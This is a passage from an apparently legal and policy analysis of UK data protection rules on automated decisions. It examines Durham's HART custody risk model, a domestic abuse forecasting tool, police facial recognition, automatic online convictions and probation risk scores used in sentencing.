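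The vote could be very close. In one of Urwin's case studies, a suspect fell in the high band with 248 votes for high, 242 for moderate and 19 for low. The police did not arrest this person again in the next two years. Another suspect received 414 votes for high. A custody officer who saw only the band could not have told these two cases apart.

Only people rated moderate were eligible for Checkpoint, Durham's alternative to prosecution. Yeung and Harkens describe it as a four-month contract with up to five conditions, such as staying out of trouble, attending drug treatment or wearing a GPS tag. People who kept to the contract avoided prosecution and a criminal record. The officer first had to be satisfied that there was enough evidence to charge.

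### What a "high" rating meant

Urwin tested HART on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, none of which Durham had used to build it. She compared each forecast with the force's records for the following two years. HART was right 62.8% of the time, against an estimate of 68.5% from the data used to build it. It identified 52.7% of the people who proved to be high risk, against an estimated 72.6%. Accuracy normally falls somewhat when developers test a model on new data, and recorded violence and sexual offences in Durham were also rising.

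Those percentages are little help to someone with a high rating, who needs to know how often such ratings are right. HART gave a high rating in 18.49% of all the 2013 events, and correct high ratings made up 6.26% of all events, so about 34% of high ratings were correct. The table below shows the same calculation for the rest of Urwin's results.

| HART's rating | Serious offence followed | Only a less serious offence followed | No offence followed |
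|---|---|---|---|
| High | 33.8% | 54.1% | 12.1% |
| Moderate | 9.6% | 63.8% | 26.6% |
| Low | 2.4% | 19.0% | 78.6% |

A high rating did carry some information. A serious offence was nearly three times as likely after a high rating as after the average custody event, where the rate was 11.9%. That is a good reason for an officer to read the file closely. But two in three high ratings were wrong, and more than half went to people who later fell into the moderate group, the group Checkpoint was for.

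HART rated 21% of the people who turned out to be moderate risk as high risk and 12% as low risk, which would have excluded a third of them from the scheme. It rated 41% of those who went on to commit a serious offence as moderate risk, which would have made them eligible.

Press reports made HART sound far more accurate. BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* and ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* reported that its low forecasts were right 98% of the time and its high forecasts 88%. The table suggests that these figures measured different things, since about 98% of people rated low did not return for a *serious* offence, while about 88% of people rated high returned for an offence of *any* kind. A sergeant who heard "88% accurate" would naturally assume that nearly nine in ten people rated high would commit a serious offence. If training repeated the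 figure without explaining it, officers would have been worse informed than if they had been given no figure.

### The officers' own forecasts

In autumn 2016 Durham asked its custody officers to forecast whether the police would arrest each suspect again in the Durham area within two years, and whether any of the new offences would be serious. HART made its own forecast at the same time, but the officers could not see it. Urwin compared the forecasts in 888 cases involving adults and found that the officers and HART agreed in 56.2% of them.

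This agreement is weaker than it sounds because HART and the officers each rated well over half of the suspects moderate. If they had assigned ratings at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed about 45% of the time. They disagreed most about the high band. Of the 134 suspects HART rated high, the officers rated 14 high, 102 moderate and 18 low. If HART's rating had decided eligibility, the 102 people whom officers rated moderate would have been ineligible for Checkpoint.

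Urwin suspected that officers preferred the middle band because they feared making a serious mistake at either end. She found the disagreement worrying because much research suggests that statistical forecasts beat human judgement.

The agreement rate shows that officers' own views often differed from HART's forecasts. It cannot show whether officers deferred to HART, because they had not seen those forecasts. Blind forecasts are still useful evidence, because a force can compare them with the ratings officers give after seeing the score. If officers rate 10% of a group of suspects high risk before seeing the score and 90% afterwards, the force knows that the score is changing their minds, which it could not learn from the final decisions alone.

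Durham then compared the accuracy of HART's predictions with that of its officers' predictions. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports preliminary results for people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. Among low ratings, 78.8% of HART's were correct, compared with 66.5% of the officers'. Barnes said that HART had done "noticeably better" overall, which overstates a gap of 1.6 percentage points, but he also said the figures showed the value of human decision-making.

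Thompson writes that HART had picked out 89.8% of the people who returned for a serious offence, and officers 81.2%, but these percentages probably measure something else. Officers rated only 6.4% of suspects in the 2016 sample high risk. If about 12% went on to a serious offence, as in 2013, officers could have picked out little more than half of them even if every high rating was correct.

HART's 53.8% accuracy was better than chance, because it chose between three bands and a random guess would be right a third of the time. The campaign group Fair Trials was therefore unfair to compare it to flipping a coin. A better comparison is with rating everyone moderate, which would have been right in 48% of the 2013 cases. HART probably beat that by only a few points in the pilot, so a sergeant who disagreed with it had no strong reason to think its forecast was more accurate than their own.

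### How many people it affected, and why it stopped

It is unclear exactly when officers began to see the ratings. In 2017 Urwin told the BBC that HART had not affected custody decisions during its trial and that she expected it to start supporting them within two or three months.

Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* reports that HART assessed 12,200 people 22,265 times between 2016 and 2021. It lists 3,292 high, 12,262 moderate and 7,111 low ratings, which add up to 400 more than the stated total, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. Either way, about 15% of the ratings were high. If the 2013 error rates held, roughly 1,800 of the high ratings went to people who belonged in the moderate band. Not all of these ratings kept someone off Checkpoint, because officers could not see the earliest ones and some suspects would not have qualified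 anyway. Fair Trials says that Durham has not released figures on how many people it diverted or prosecuted after an assessment.

Durham says it stopped using HART in September 2020, although the Fair Trials figures run into 2021. Thompson reports that, according to the force, constantly refining and refreshing the model to meet ethical and legal standards took too many resources. This is plausible, because by 2020 the original model's data were at least eight years old, and Urwin had suggested in 2016 that regular rebuilding might be prudent. Durham is unlikely to be the only force with this problem. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, warn that organisations often deploy such tools with few or no staff who can tell when a model has stopped working properly.

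### Two criticisms and a defence

Urwin's case studies support Yeung and Harkens's first criticism, that HART predicted arrests and not offences. Three of them concern what she calls the most dangerous kind of error, in which HART rated someone low risk who then committed a serious offence. In two, the police arrested the person for a sexual offence and took no further action. In the third, they charged the person with arson and grievous bodily harm, and a court found the person not guilty. Nobody proved that any of the three had committed the offence for which HART's forecast was counted as wrong.

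Three cases cannot show how often this happened, especially as Urwin chose one of them deliberately. But it affects how to read every figure in the table. The 33.8% is the share of high ratings followed by a serious offence in the records, which included arrests that led to no further action and left out offences that Durham's officers never learned of. Someone arrested by another force in Newcastle, for example, could have been counted as not offending.

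The second criticism is that Durham chose to avoid the wrong kind of error. The force considered it worse to rate a dangerous person low than to rate a harmless person high, and Barnes weighted the model accordingly. In 2013 HART's forecast was too high in 25.8% of cases and too low in 11.4%. Yeung and Harkens argue that this weighting reverses the priorities of criminal law, which accepts that some guilty people will go free so that fewer innocent people are convicted. In their view, the weighting unjustifiably violated the suspect's right to be presumed innocent.

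HART's developers defended the weighting openly. "Not all errors are equal," Urwin said in the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. In her thesis, she argues that custody officers make errors too, without anyone having decided which kind to avoid. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes, 2018) adds that HART only gave advice. The model used only Durham's records, so officers would often know something that outweighed the forecast, and it would "not fetter the options available to them".

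The argument about innocence is more convincing for detention than for Checkpoint. Yeung and Harkens illustrate it with a defendant held in prison before trial, who loses their liberty if the forecast is wrong. A suspect who does not get a place on Checkpoint may face prosecution, but the court must still presume them innocent.

In a footnote they make a narrower point that is harder to answer. Only people rated moderate risk were eligible for Checkpoint, so mistaking a high-risk person for a low-risk one, the error Durham most wanted to avoid, made no difference to eligibility. Eligibility depended on the boundaries of the moderate band, and the weighting pushed people out of that band by making high ratings more common.

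The claim that HART was merely advisory is also difficult to reconcile with the eligibility rule. If only people rated moderate risk were eligible for Checkpoint, an officer who disagreed with a high rating could choose other outcomes but could not offer Checkpoint, the programme HART was meant to support. If officers could make exceptions, the claim is fair, but nobody has published how often they did.

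### Would HART pass the new test?

Durham stopped using HART more than five years before section 50A took effect. If a force introduced the same system today, whether its decisions were solely automated would depend first on the eligibility rule. A strict rule would make refusals based on a high rating solely automated, as any fixed cut-off would.

If officers could make exceptions, Durham's practice of asking them for their own forecasts would help the force show meaningful review. An officer who has to predict what a suspect will do must at least think about that suspect. But two yes-or-no answers do not show that the officer read the file, and predicting what a suspect will do is different from deciding whether Checkpoint would suit them. The force would still need evidence that officers reconsidered the refusal itself.

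Officers would also need to understand the rating. Oswald and colleagues say that HART contained more than 4.2 million decision points, which would take a huge amount of time to understand fully. An officer did not need that much detail. It would have taken little effort to show the votes, a list of the predictors, and a note that one high rating in three proved correct, and this would have given the officer information to weigh.

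The same article proposes ALGO-CARE, a checklist for police algorithms. The first item is whether an officer "retain[s] decision-making discretion". Discretion is necessary under section 50A but not enough, since Sergeant Allen had it and still signed Lewis's refusal in ten seconds. Later items are more useful, such as whether the force can justify the rate of false positives and explain the effect of each factor.

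HART might have fallen under the ban on using sensitive data. Fair Trials says that Durham fed it postcode profiles bought from the credit-reference company Experian, one of which was called "Asian Heritage". A force that used a category with this name would find it much harder to argue that its data revealed nothing about racial or ethnic origin than a force that used plain postcodes. If a court found that the data did reveal this, and an officer had merely signed off the rating, the force would be in breach of section 50B unless one of its exceptions applied.

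### West Yorkshire's domestic abuse tool

West Yorkshire Police has since planned human review more carefully for a tool that forecasts domestic abuse. The tool's main users would be safeguarding staff and officers who respond to incidents, not custody sergeants. The force developed it with advice from the ICO between March 2024 and July 2025, in the regulator's "sandbox", a free service for organisations trying out new uses of personal data.

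The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2025) explains that the tool classifies each incident by whether no further abuse, less serious abuse or more serious abuse is likely in the next year. Its developers trained it on about 250,000 incidents, using more than 140 predictors, and tested it on another 250,000. The force removed postcodes from the data to limit bias.

Officers already use a questionnaire called DASH to grade the risk to victims. Kent and colleagues cite a study in which officers' predictions based on DASH were not much better than chance, but argue that an imperfect tool is often better than none. They also point out that DASH's grades determine who receives specialist help. An inaccurate grade can therefore harm a victim if it is too low or a suspect if it is too high. Both are data subjects, so a significant decision could affect either.

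The ICO advised that the system should produce a score only after the officer has made their own assessment, to ensure "meaningful human intervention at each stage". This would make Durham's blind forecast a permanent safeguard. The force would use access logs to check that officers made their assessments first. The ICO also told the force to record when officers disagreed with the score. If the records show that they almost never disagree, the force will need to find out why.

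Training was to cover the tool's error rates and the risks of trusting the score too much or ignoring it out of distrust. The ICO and the force also discussed whether to show officers how much each factor counted. The ICO thought this could help an officer justify disagreeing with the score, for example if a factor that strongly affected it mattered less in a particular case. The force preferred to consider covering the weightings in training, to avoid giving officers too much technical detail while they used the tool. Covering them in training should be enough for section 50A if officers remember it, though a short list of the main factors on the screen would be more reliable.

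Under the force's first plan, a supervisor would also do an extra review if the tool rated a case high and DASH rated it lower. The force asked whether sending a case for this review could itself be a significant automated decision. The ICO told it to work out whether a case could gain or lose a particular outcome purely because the two ratings differed. If every case already went through several human checks, the extra one might make no significant difference. The ICO gave this advice under the old section 49, but it should hold under the new law, which covers only adverse effects.

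According to the report, a supervisor gave a case extra review if the officer graded it lower than the tool did, but not if the officer graded it higher. Officers might learn to grade higher to avoid this scrutiny. The imbalance is reasonable because someone can die if a dangerous case is missed, and a supervisor who reads the case properly adds a human judgement. But the suspect may face a protective order as a result, so the supervisor should feel as free to reject the tool's higher score as to accept it.

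West Yorkshire planned a six-month trial in Leeds, with the accuracy of the results measured after a year. Two other forces were working on something similar. *Hampshire and Thames Valley Police DARAT*, a public record of their domestic abuse models, describes the models as in development and not yet used for operational decisions.

### Checking a face match

Facial recognition software identifies images that probably show the same person, rather than predicting what someone will do. It uses sensitive biometric data, so the ban in section 50B would apply to an arrest based on a match that no officer had meaningfully considered. The general power of arrest in PACE would be unlikely to authorise such an arrest, because it requires an officer to have reasonable grounds for suspicion.

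A study of live facial recognition in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice, reported by SE Londoner, concluded that even a correct alert does not by itself give British police reasonable suspicion. A court might disagree where an officer has confirmed that the person is wanted on a warrant. According to the same article, 46% of alerts in 2025 deployments led to an arrest. The other 54% did not, which suggests that officers do not simply follow the software, though some correct matches would not have called for an arrest.

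An officer in the street is better placed to check a facial recognition match than a custody sergeant is to check a forecast, because the officer can look at both faces, ask the person's name and see some identification. However, much of this checking happens after the person has been stopped. In 2024 officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after cameras wrongly matched him with someone on a watchlist. He and one other person later challenged the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology in the High Court and lost. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* says the court found that the force's policy complied with human rights law and contained effective safeguards, but this does not show that the officer's check was meaningful in any particular stop.

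Retrospective facial recognition is harder to check well. The police take an image, perhaps from a shop's camera, and software searches a database for the most similar faces. Anyone it picks out by mistake will probably look like the suspect, so an officer adds very little by agreeing that the faces look alike. A better check uses evidence that the software did not have, such as where the person was at the time.

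The algorithm that forces across the UK used to search the Police National Database also had a more general fault. The ICO said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just learned of "historical bias" in the algorithm, and was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, quotes the underlying finding that, in limited circumstances, the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results. As in *Bridges*, an officer who looked at one match at a time could not have discovered this bias.

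The ICO has started to audit how police forces use facial recognition. It was "encouraged" by its first audit, of South Wales and Gwent Police, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live deployments after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias.

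Muncaster reports that by August 2026 the ICO had found inconsistent compliance across five forces and called for significant improvements, including in training, record-keeping, senior oversight and checks for accuracy. Forces did better with live facial recognition than with retrospective searches. The ICO warned that a false match could lead to a wrongful accusation or arrest. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*, it made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. These findings are mostly about how forces are run rather than how carefully officers look at each match, but a force with weak training and poor records will struggle to prove that its officers' checks were meaningful.

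National guidance encourages officers to use these tools but gives them less help in deciding when to disagree with the results. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches, and not to close any investigation before running images through the available databases. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, has general principles on risk. According to Kent and colleagues' summary, officers should make proportionate and defensible decisions, record them and review them regularly. The National Police Chiefs' Council adopted a covenant in 2023 that commits forces to lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust use of AI. An officer who followed all these principles would probably pass the statutory test,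 but they are too general to help a sergeant decide how much weight to give a "high" rating or a face match.

A custody sergeant usually hears about a match from the arresting officer, as one of the reasons for the arrest. Before deciding whether to charge or detain the suspect, the sergeant should look at both images and ask what else connects the suspect to the crime. If the arresting officer has no other evidence, the sergeant should hesitate to treat a colleague's agreement with the software as a second piece of evidence.

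## Do these rules bind a judge?

If a court convicts Lewis of the burglary, the judge will probably see his risk scores in the pre-sentence report. As Part 3 is worded, its rules on automated decisions apply to that court as they do to a police force. They are much harder to enforce against a court, because the ICO is not allowed to supervise judicial work, and the panel of judges that handles complaints instead will not look into a judge's decision.

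### Courts in the text of Part 3

Schedule 7 to the *Data Protection Act 2018* lists courts as competent authorities and makes no exception for judicial work. Part 3 covers a court's use of personal data for a law enforcement purpose, which section 31 defines to include prosecuting offences and executing penalties. The definition does not mention sentencing. But section 43(3) removes certain rights in criminal proceedings, and that would be largely pointless if Part 3 did not apply to criminal courts.

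Those rights, in sections 44 to 48, let people find out how a controller uses their data, see the data, have mistakes corrected, and have data erased or its use restricted. None of them applies to data in a judicial decision or in other documents created for a criminal case by a court or on its behalf. Without this exclusion, Lewis could demand the judge's notes or ask for a correction to a ruling in which the judge disbelieved him. The exclusion may also cover the pre-sentence report, since a probation officer writes it at the court's request. It is less likely to cover the OASys record that the report draws on if probation also keeps that record to manage him.

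The exclusion in section 43(3) stops at section 48, so it does not cover the rules on automated decisions in sections 50A to 50D. This looks deliberate, because Article 18 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which section 43(3) follows, let states adjust the rights to information, access, correction and erasure in criminal cases but did not mention automated decisions. When Parliament introduced the new rules, it also updated the reference to automated decisions in section 43(1) and left section 43(3) unchanged, but this was a routine update and may not mean that Parliament considered judges.

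The best argument that the rules don't bind judges comes from ministers' power under section 50D to say what human involvement counts as meaningful. If the rules bind judges, a minister could in principle declare how much attention a judge must pay to a case, which is hard to reconcile with judicial independence. A court might infer that Parliament never meant the word "decision" to include a criminal sentence. But it could also read the minister's power narrowly and leave the rules themselves in force, which is simpler and departs less from the Act's wording.

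### Who handles complaints about judges

Section 117, in the part of the Act headed *The Information Commissioner*, provides that nothing in the Act or the UK GDPR "permits or requires the Commissioner to exercise functions" over personal data that a court or an individual processes in a judicial capacity. This restricts the regulator but does not release courts from their duties under Part 3.

The Judicial Data Protection Panel took over the supervision in May 2018. Unlike Ireland, the UK did not create such a body by statute. According to the panel's terms of reference, the law excludes the regulator in the expectation that judges will set up their own body. Sir Mark Warby, a Court of Appeal judge who sat on the panel, wrote that it had three judges and received about a hundred queries and complaints in its first three years. About half were not strictly within its remit.

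The Judicial Data Protection Panel's *Judicial Data Processing Complaints Handling Policy* (2026) would rule out a complaint about Lewis's sentence. It excludes complaints about a judge's decision or order, about alleged bias, and about "a judge not reading documents". Yet Sergeant Allen's refusal was a solely automated decision because the sergeant signed it without reading the file. The policy discusses requests for access and correction at some length but does not mention automated decisions. The panel cannot impose a sanction when it upholds a complaint, though it can refer a serious matter to the Senior Presiding Judge.

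There is good reason to keep the ICO out of judicial decisions, because a regulator that could order a judge to reconsider a sentence would have power over the outcome of criminal cases, and defendants can already challenge those outcomes in the appeal courts. But appeal courts see only the cases that reach them, and without the ICO, nobody inspects courts' general use of scores in the way the ICO has begun to inspect police forces' use of facial recognition.

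Much therefore depends on what counts as judicial work. Under the panel's policy, "judicial capacity" should be interpreted broadly and covers jurors and court staff authorised to exercise judicial functions. The policy does not list probation officers. They advise the court but do not make its decisions, so the ICO should be able to investigate how probation produces its scores, even when only a judge reads them.

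### Orders and damages

People can also go to court themselves. Under section 167 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, a court can order a controller to comply with the law, and section 169 provides compensation, including for distress, for breaches of Part 3. Neither section has an exception for judges.

Even so, a claim for damages over a sentence would very probably fail. The common law protects judges from being sued for judicial acts done in good faith, and the Courts Act 2003 gives magistrates similar protection for matters within their jurisdiction. Courts do not usually read general words in a statute as removing such protection. Lewis could argue that Parliament expressly limited damages for judicial acts in the Human Rights Act 1998 and could have done the same here. He could also sue the court, or the ministry that runs it, and argue that immunity belongs only to the judge. But the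 Crown has its own statutory protection against claims in tort over judicial acts, and a judge would be reluctant to let a data protection claim bypass it.

A compliance order faces a different obstacle, because the High Court or a county court would be telling a criminal court to reconsider a sentence outside the appeal system. Under section 167, a court "may" make an order but does not have to, and civil courts generally refuse to hear claims that are really attacks on the result of a criminal case.

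The nearest authority is *X v Transcription Agency* (2023), in which a man sought his personal data from a judge and a transcription company. Both relied on the general regime's exemption for judicial work. According to the law firm Wiggin, the High Court refused to limit that exemption to writing judgments and making decisions. Another firm, Trowers & Hamlins, notes that it can cover a judge's communications with court staff and third parties, and that it continues to apply after judgment. The case suggests that the High Court will protect judicial independence where the wording allows it, but it was about access to data, so it did not settle whether a judge could owe damages under Part 3.

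### Whose decision is the sentence?

Section 50C applies to a significant decision "taken by or on behalf of a controller". In a police station the controller is the chief constable, but a sentencing hearing has two possible controllers. The Ministry of Justice, which runs probation, decides how OASys and OGRS work and what goes into them. The judge then uses the result for the court's own purpose.

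Three answers are possible:

- **The court is the controller of what it does with the report.** It decides why it is using the data, which is to sentence Lewis, and how. The sentence is then a decision "taken by" a controller, and if no human were meaningfully involved the court would owe Lewis the safeguards.
- **The Ministry is the only controller that matters, because the data came from its systems.** But then nobody would owe Lewis safeguards for the sentence. A judge does not sentence people on behalf of the Ministry of Justice, and the Constitutional Reform Act 2005 forbids ministers to seek to influence particular judicial decisions.
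- **The two are joint controllers.** Under section 58 that requires them to decide the purposes and means of the processing together. A judge who orders a report has no say in the weights or the cut-offs, so at most they share responsibility for passing the report from one to the other.

No court appears to have ruled on this under Part 3. The first answer, that courts can be controllers of the data in their own cases, fits the Act best. Schedule 7 would otherwise have little reason to list courts, and section 117 refers to the processing of data "by" courts and judges. That answer also makes the Ministry responsible for the score and the court responsible for the sentence.

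The division matters in practice if a score can itself be a decision, as in SCHUFA. If a high score disqualifies Lewis from a rehabilitation course before the judge is involved, the Ministry has made that decision, so neither section 117 nor judicial immunity covers the decision, and the ICO could investigate. If the score is only evidence, the Ministry has made no decision about him by producing it, and the only decision is the sentence.

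If a judge simply adopted a score that drew on health data, the sentence would need legal authority under section 50B. Statutes give courts the power to pass sentence, so in one sense the law authorises every sentence within that power. But it would be odd to treat a power given to a court as permission for a computer to exercise it. When Parliament wanted convictions and penalties without a magistrate, it wrote a detailed procedure for them.

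### A conviction with no magistrate

The *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* created the automatic online conviction, for minor offences that cannot lead to prison. It added sections 16G to 16M to the *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980*. Suppose that Lewis, as well as being a burglary suspect, once boarded a train without a ticket. The procedure would go as follows:

1. The rail company's prosecutor sends him a written charge and a notice explaining the online option, if the prosecutor thinks it appropriate.
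2. Lewis has 15 business days to accept online. By accepting, he pleads guilty and agrees to both the conviction and the penalty.
3. He can change his mind within the next five business days. After that his conviction takes effect automatically, under *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment No. 2) Rules 2023*.
4. He receives a notice of the conviction and penalty, and has 28 days from the conviction to pay.

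The government's draft regulations, *The Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2024), set the fine at £66 for travelling by train without a ticket and £123 for fishing without a licence. With a 40% surcharge on the train fine, Lewis would owe £92.40, plus prosecution costs and up to £10 in compensation.

Nobody seems to have been convicted through the automatic online procedure yet. Sections 16G to 16M have been in force since 7 November 2023, but they have no effect until regulations specify the offences. The government laid draft regulations before Parliament that December and withdrew them on 23 January 2024, according to UK Parliament's record of the draft (2023). In *Single Justice Procedure and Automatic Online Conviction and Penalty*, a practice note updated in May 2026, the barrister Alex McHugh says the list of offences has still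 not been made.

The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft called this "an entirely automated process" that removed the need for a magistrate. That sounds like an admission that the decision would be solely automated. But according to Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’*, the Ministry had earlier assured critics that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm". The Ministry's reasoning, in its impact assessment *Online convictions/statutory fixed fine*, was that the fine would follow "by operation of legislation".

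On that view there is no decision for section 50A to apply to. Parliament and the Lord Chancellor set the rule, Lewis pleads guilty, and the outcome follows automatically under the law. The ICO's draft guidance partly supports this view, because it excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has set. The software predicts nothing about Lewis, and he would pay the same fine as anyone else.

However, section 16K treats the conviction as one "by the specified magistrates' court" and the fine as imposed by that court. Taken literally, this makes the conviction a decision by a court in which no magistrate took part, and a conviction plainly has an adverse legal effect. The counter-argument is that section 16K is a legal fiction, created so that the ordinary rules on collecting fines will work, and courts do not normally extend a legal fiction beyond its purpose.

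If there is a decision, Lewis himself cannot have supplied the human involvement. Section 50A does not specify whose involvement it means, but section 50B makes a separate exception for people who explicitly consent to the use of their data, and that exception would hardly be needed if a person's own agreement turned an automated decision into a human one. The prosecutor is a stronger candidate, because they chose to offer the option and set the costs and any compensation. But the prosecutor does this before Lewis pleads, and has no part in the conviction or the size of the fine.

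The ban in section 50B would cause no difficulty. A missing train ticket involves no sensitive data, and in any case the 1980 Act authorises the conviction in express terms. Section 50C would require safeguards, and the procedure already has most of them:

| Safeguard in section 50C | Automatic online conviction |
|---|---|
| Information | A notice before the plea and another after the conviction |
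| Representations | Lewis can apply to a magistrates' court. It must let him attend and make his case before it refuses to set the conviction aside |
| Human intervention | The court can cancel the conviction, or replace the penalty, if either seems unjust |
| Contesting the decision | The same application. He cannot appeal to the Crown Court against the conviction |

The weakest point is that section 16L, which lists what the notice of conviction must contain, does not require it to tell Lewis that he can ask a court to set the conviction aside. This omission would matter most to someone who never pleaded guilty, because section 16G treats a plea sent in a person's name as that person's own. If section 50C applies, the notice, or something sent with it, should explain how to reach a magistrate.

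The Ministry's argument that no court decides anything would also be awkward for the Ministry, because it could allow the ICO to supervise the software that records the conviction. Section 117 excludes only courts and individuals acting judicially from the ICO's supervision, and on the Ministry's argument the conviction is nobody's judicial act.

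## What do judges do with risk scores?

Outside that narrow online procedure, a magistrate or judge decides every sentence in England and Wales, usually after hearing from both sides. If section 50A applies to a sentence, what matters is how the judge used any score in the pre-sentence report. Appeal judgments show some of this, and the problem is not always that the judge relied too heavily on a score. In each of two 2025 cases, the tools rated the defendant low risk, the probation report gave a higher rating, and the judge found the defendant dangerous without good enough reasons.

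### How OASys and OGRS produce a score

OASys combines a long questionnaire with formulas that turn some of the answers into percentages. Prison or probation staff record a person's convictions and answer questions about topics such as housing, work, drinking and attitudes. Statewatch lists current or pending psychiatric treatment among the inputs. That is clearly health data, which section 50B protects.

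OGRS is a much shorter formula based on age, sex and criminal record, and staff can calculate it without meeting the person. For years they used its third version, OGRS3. The Ministry of Justice built a fourth version but never gave it to staff, for lack of resources, according to *Revalidation*, the Ministry's own study of its tools (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024). The Ministry did use part of the fourth version to adjust its national statistics, as its *Technical guide to proven reoffending* explains.

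HMPPS introduced a new set of predictors in early 2026. The names below come from its *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020*, which dates from March 2026 despite its title, and from the *Interim Guidance on Case Allocation processes* (2026) for probation staff in courts.

| What it predicts within two years | Earlier tool | Tool in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any proven reoffending | OGRS3 | ARP |
| Violent reoffending | OVP | VRP (Violent Reoffending Predictor) |
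| Serious violence | Part of RSR | SVRP (Serious Violent Reoffending Predictor) |
| Sexual reoffending, for men with a sexual offending history | OSP | SRP (Sexual Reoffending Predictor) |
| Any serious violent or sexual reoffending | RSR | CSRP, which combines the SVRP and SRP |

The first row is partly an inference, because ARP seems to do the job OGRS used to do. Most of the new tools come in two versions. The brief version uses fixed facts such as age and convictions, while the extended version adds factors that can change, such as employment and drug use. HMPPS prefers the extended version, which requires a fuller assessment but is more accurate.

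A "high" score starts at 60% on the VRP but at 3% on the CSRP, because serious offences are rare. The average CSRP score among people supervised in the community was about 1.6% in June 2023, so someone at 4% is well above average. Even so, if the score is right, about 96 in every 100 people who score 4% will have no proven serious offence in the next two years.

The boundaries between bands have also moved. A score of 2% was low on the old RSR, where the lowest band ran up to 2.99%, but it is medium on the CSRP. A judge who compared the labels in an old report and a new one could think a defendant had become more dangerous when only the cut-off had changed.

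### How accurate were the earlier tools?

Craik and colleagues followed 81,258 people who started a community sentence or left prison on licence in the second half of 2018. OGRS3 had predicted that about 49% would have a proven reoffence within two years, and about 45% did. When one person who reoffended was compared with one who did not, OGRS3 gave the reoffender the higher score about 74% of the time. RSR did the same for serious offences about 75% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so these results are respectable, but both tools still ranked about one pair in four in the wrong order.

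The tool for contact sexual offences did worse. Among men with a history of sexual offending, it predicted that about 1% would be convicted or cautioned for another contact offence within two years, but about 2.2% were. HMPPS has since revised the tool.

The results by ethnicity are harder to interpret because records of reoffending depend partly on whom the police arrest. RSR underestimated proven serious reoffending by 0.43 percentage points overall, but by 1.37 points for Black people and 1.68 for people of mixed ethnicity. It therefore did not exaggerate Black defendants' chances of a recorded serious offence, but the study cannot show whether it was right about actual behaviour. OGRS3 was also worse at ranking Black and mixed-ethnicity people by risk than White and Asian people. These figures are all for the earlier tools, and the 2026 versions may not have the same strengths and faults.

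### From a percentage to a judgement of serious harm

A probation officer chooses the "risk of serious harm" level in a pre-sentence report using judgement, not a formula. The officer starts with the scores, considers what makes serious harm more or less likely in this person's case and how soon it might happen, and then assigns a level from low to very high. A high level means that a seriously harmful event could happen at any time, but it does not correspond to any percentage.

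Suppose Lewis scores 60% on the ARP and 2% on the CSRP. He will probably be convicted of something again, but he is unlikely to injure anyone badly. His CSRP score gives the officer a starting point of medium. If the officer finds that Lewis has settled work and no history of violence, the officer can choose low, but must have a clear reason for thinking the score is too high. Likewise, an officer who chooses high for someone with a low score must be able to explain why the score is too low.

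HMPPS expects its staff to recognise circumstances that the CSRP score leaves out, but not to understand the mathematics behind it. Recognising those circumstances is roughly what a reviewer needs to question a score without seeing its formula. But HMPPS also warns staff that overriding the scores in domestic abuse cases usually makes predictions of reoffending less accurate. An officer who remembers that warning may hesitate to depart from a score even with good reason.

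### What the judge and the defence see

Court probation staff who prepare a report should calculate the ARP, CSRP, VRP and SRP, using the extended CSRP if they have interviewed the defendant. The judge reads the results as the report's author presents them. Under section 32 of the Sentencing Act 2020, the defence and the prosecution normally receive the report too.

The report does not normally set out all the OASys answers behind a score or how much each one counted. It is also unlikely to include the tool's error rates. Craik and colleagues' study is public, but a defence advocate has to know that it exists. The report's writer does not usually give evidence, so the advocate can criticise the report but rarely gets to question the writer. An advocate could spot an extra conviction by comparing the report with the police record, but would find it much harder to notice that someone had given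 Lewis the wrong rating for temper control.

If the court sentences Lewis without a report, the judge may not see a new score. Probation staff calculate the scores afterwards, using a standalone calculator. For people sent to prison, software then uses the case record to decide whether they need "enhanced" or "normal" resources. HMPPS has automated this step, which used to require staff to answer a set of questions. This allocation is closer to a solely automated decision than anything the judge does, though it may not affect a prisoner seriously enough to count as a significant decision.

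### The legal test for dangerousness

A forecast matters most when a court decides whether an offender is "dangerous". That finding can lead to an extended sentence, which lengthens supervision after prison and generally gives the Parole Board a say over release. Under section 280 of the Sentencing Act 2020, the court can make the finding only if it considers there is a "significant risk to members of the public of serious harm" from further offences on a statutory list of violent, sexual and terrorist crimes. Ordinary burglary is not on the list, so Lewis could not receive an extended sentence for it.

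Under section 308, a judge must take into account all available information about the offence, and may also consider other convictions, any pattern of behaviour and any other information about the offender. A risk score is other information about the offender, so judges may use one but do not have to.

In *R v Lang* (2005), the leading case, the Court of Appeal held that a significant risk means more than a mere possibility, but it did not set a percentage. A CSRP score of 4% is "high" on HMPPS's scale, but a judge cannot tell from that label whether 4% is significant in law. The court also held that a judge is guided but not bound by the risk assessment in a report. A judge considering departing from it should let both advocates address the point, and should usually give reasons for the conclusion.

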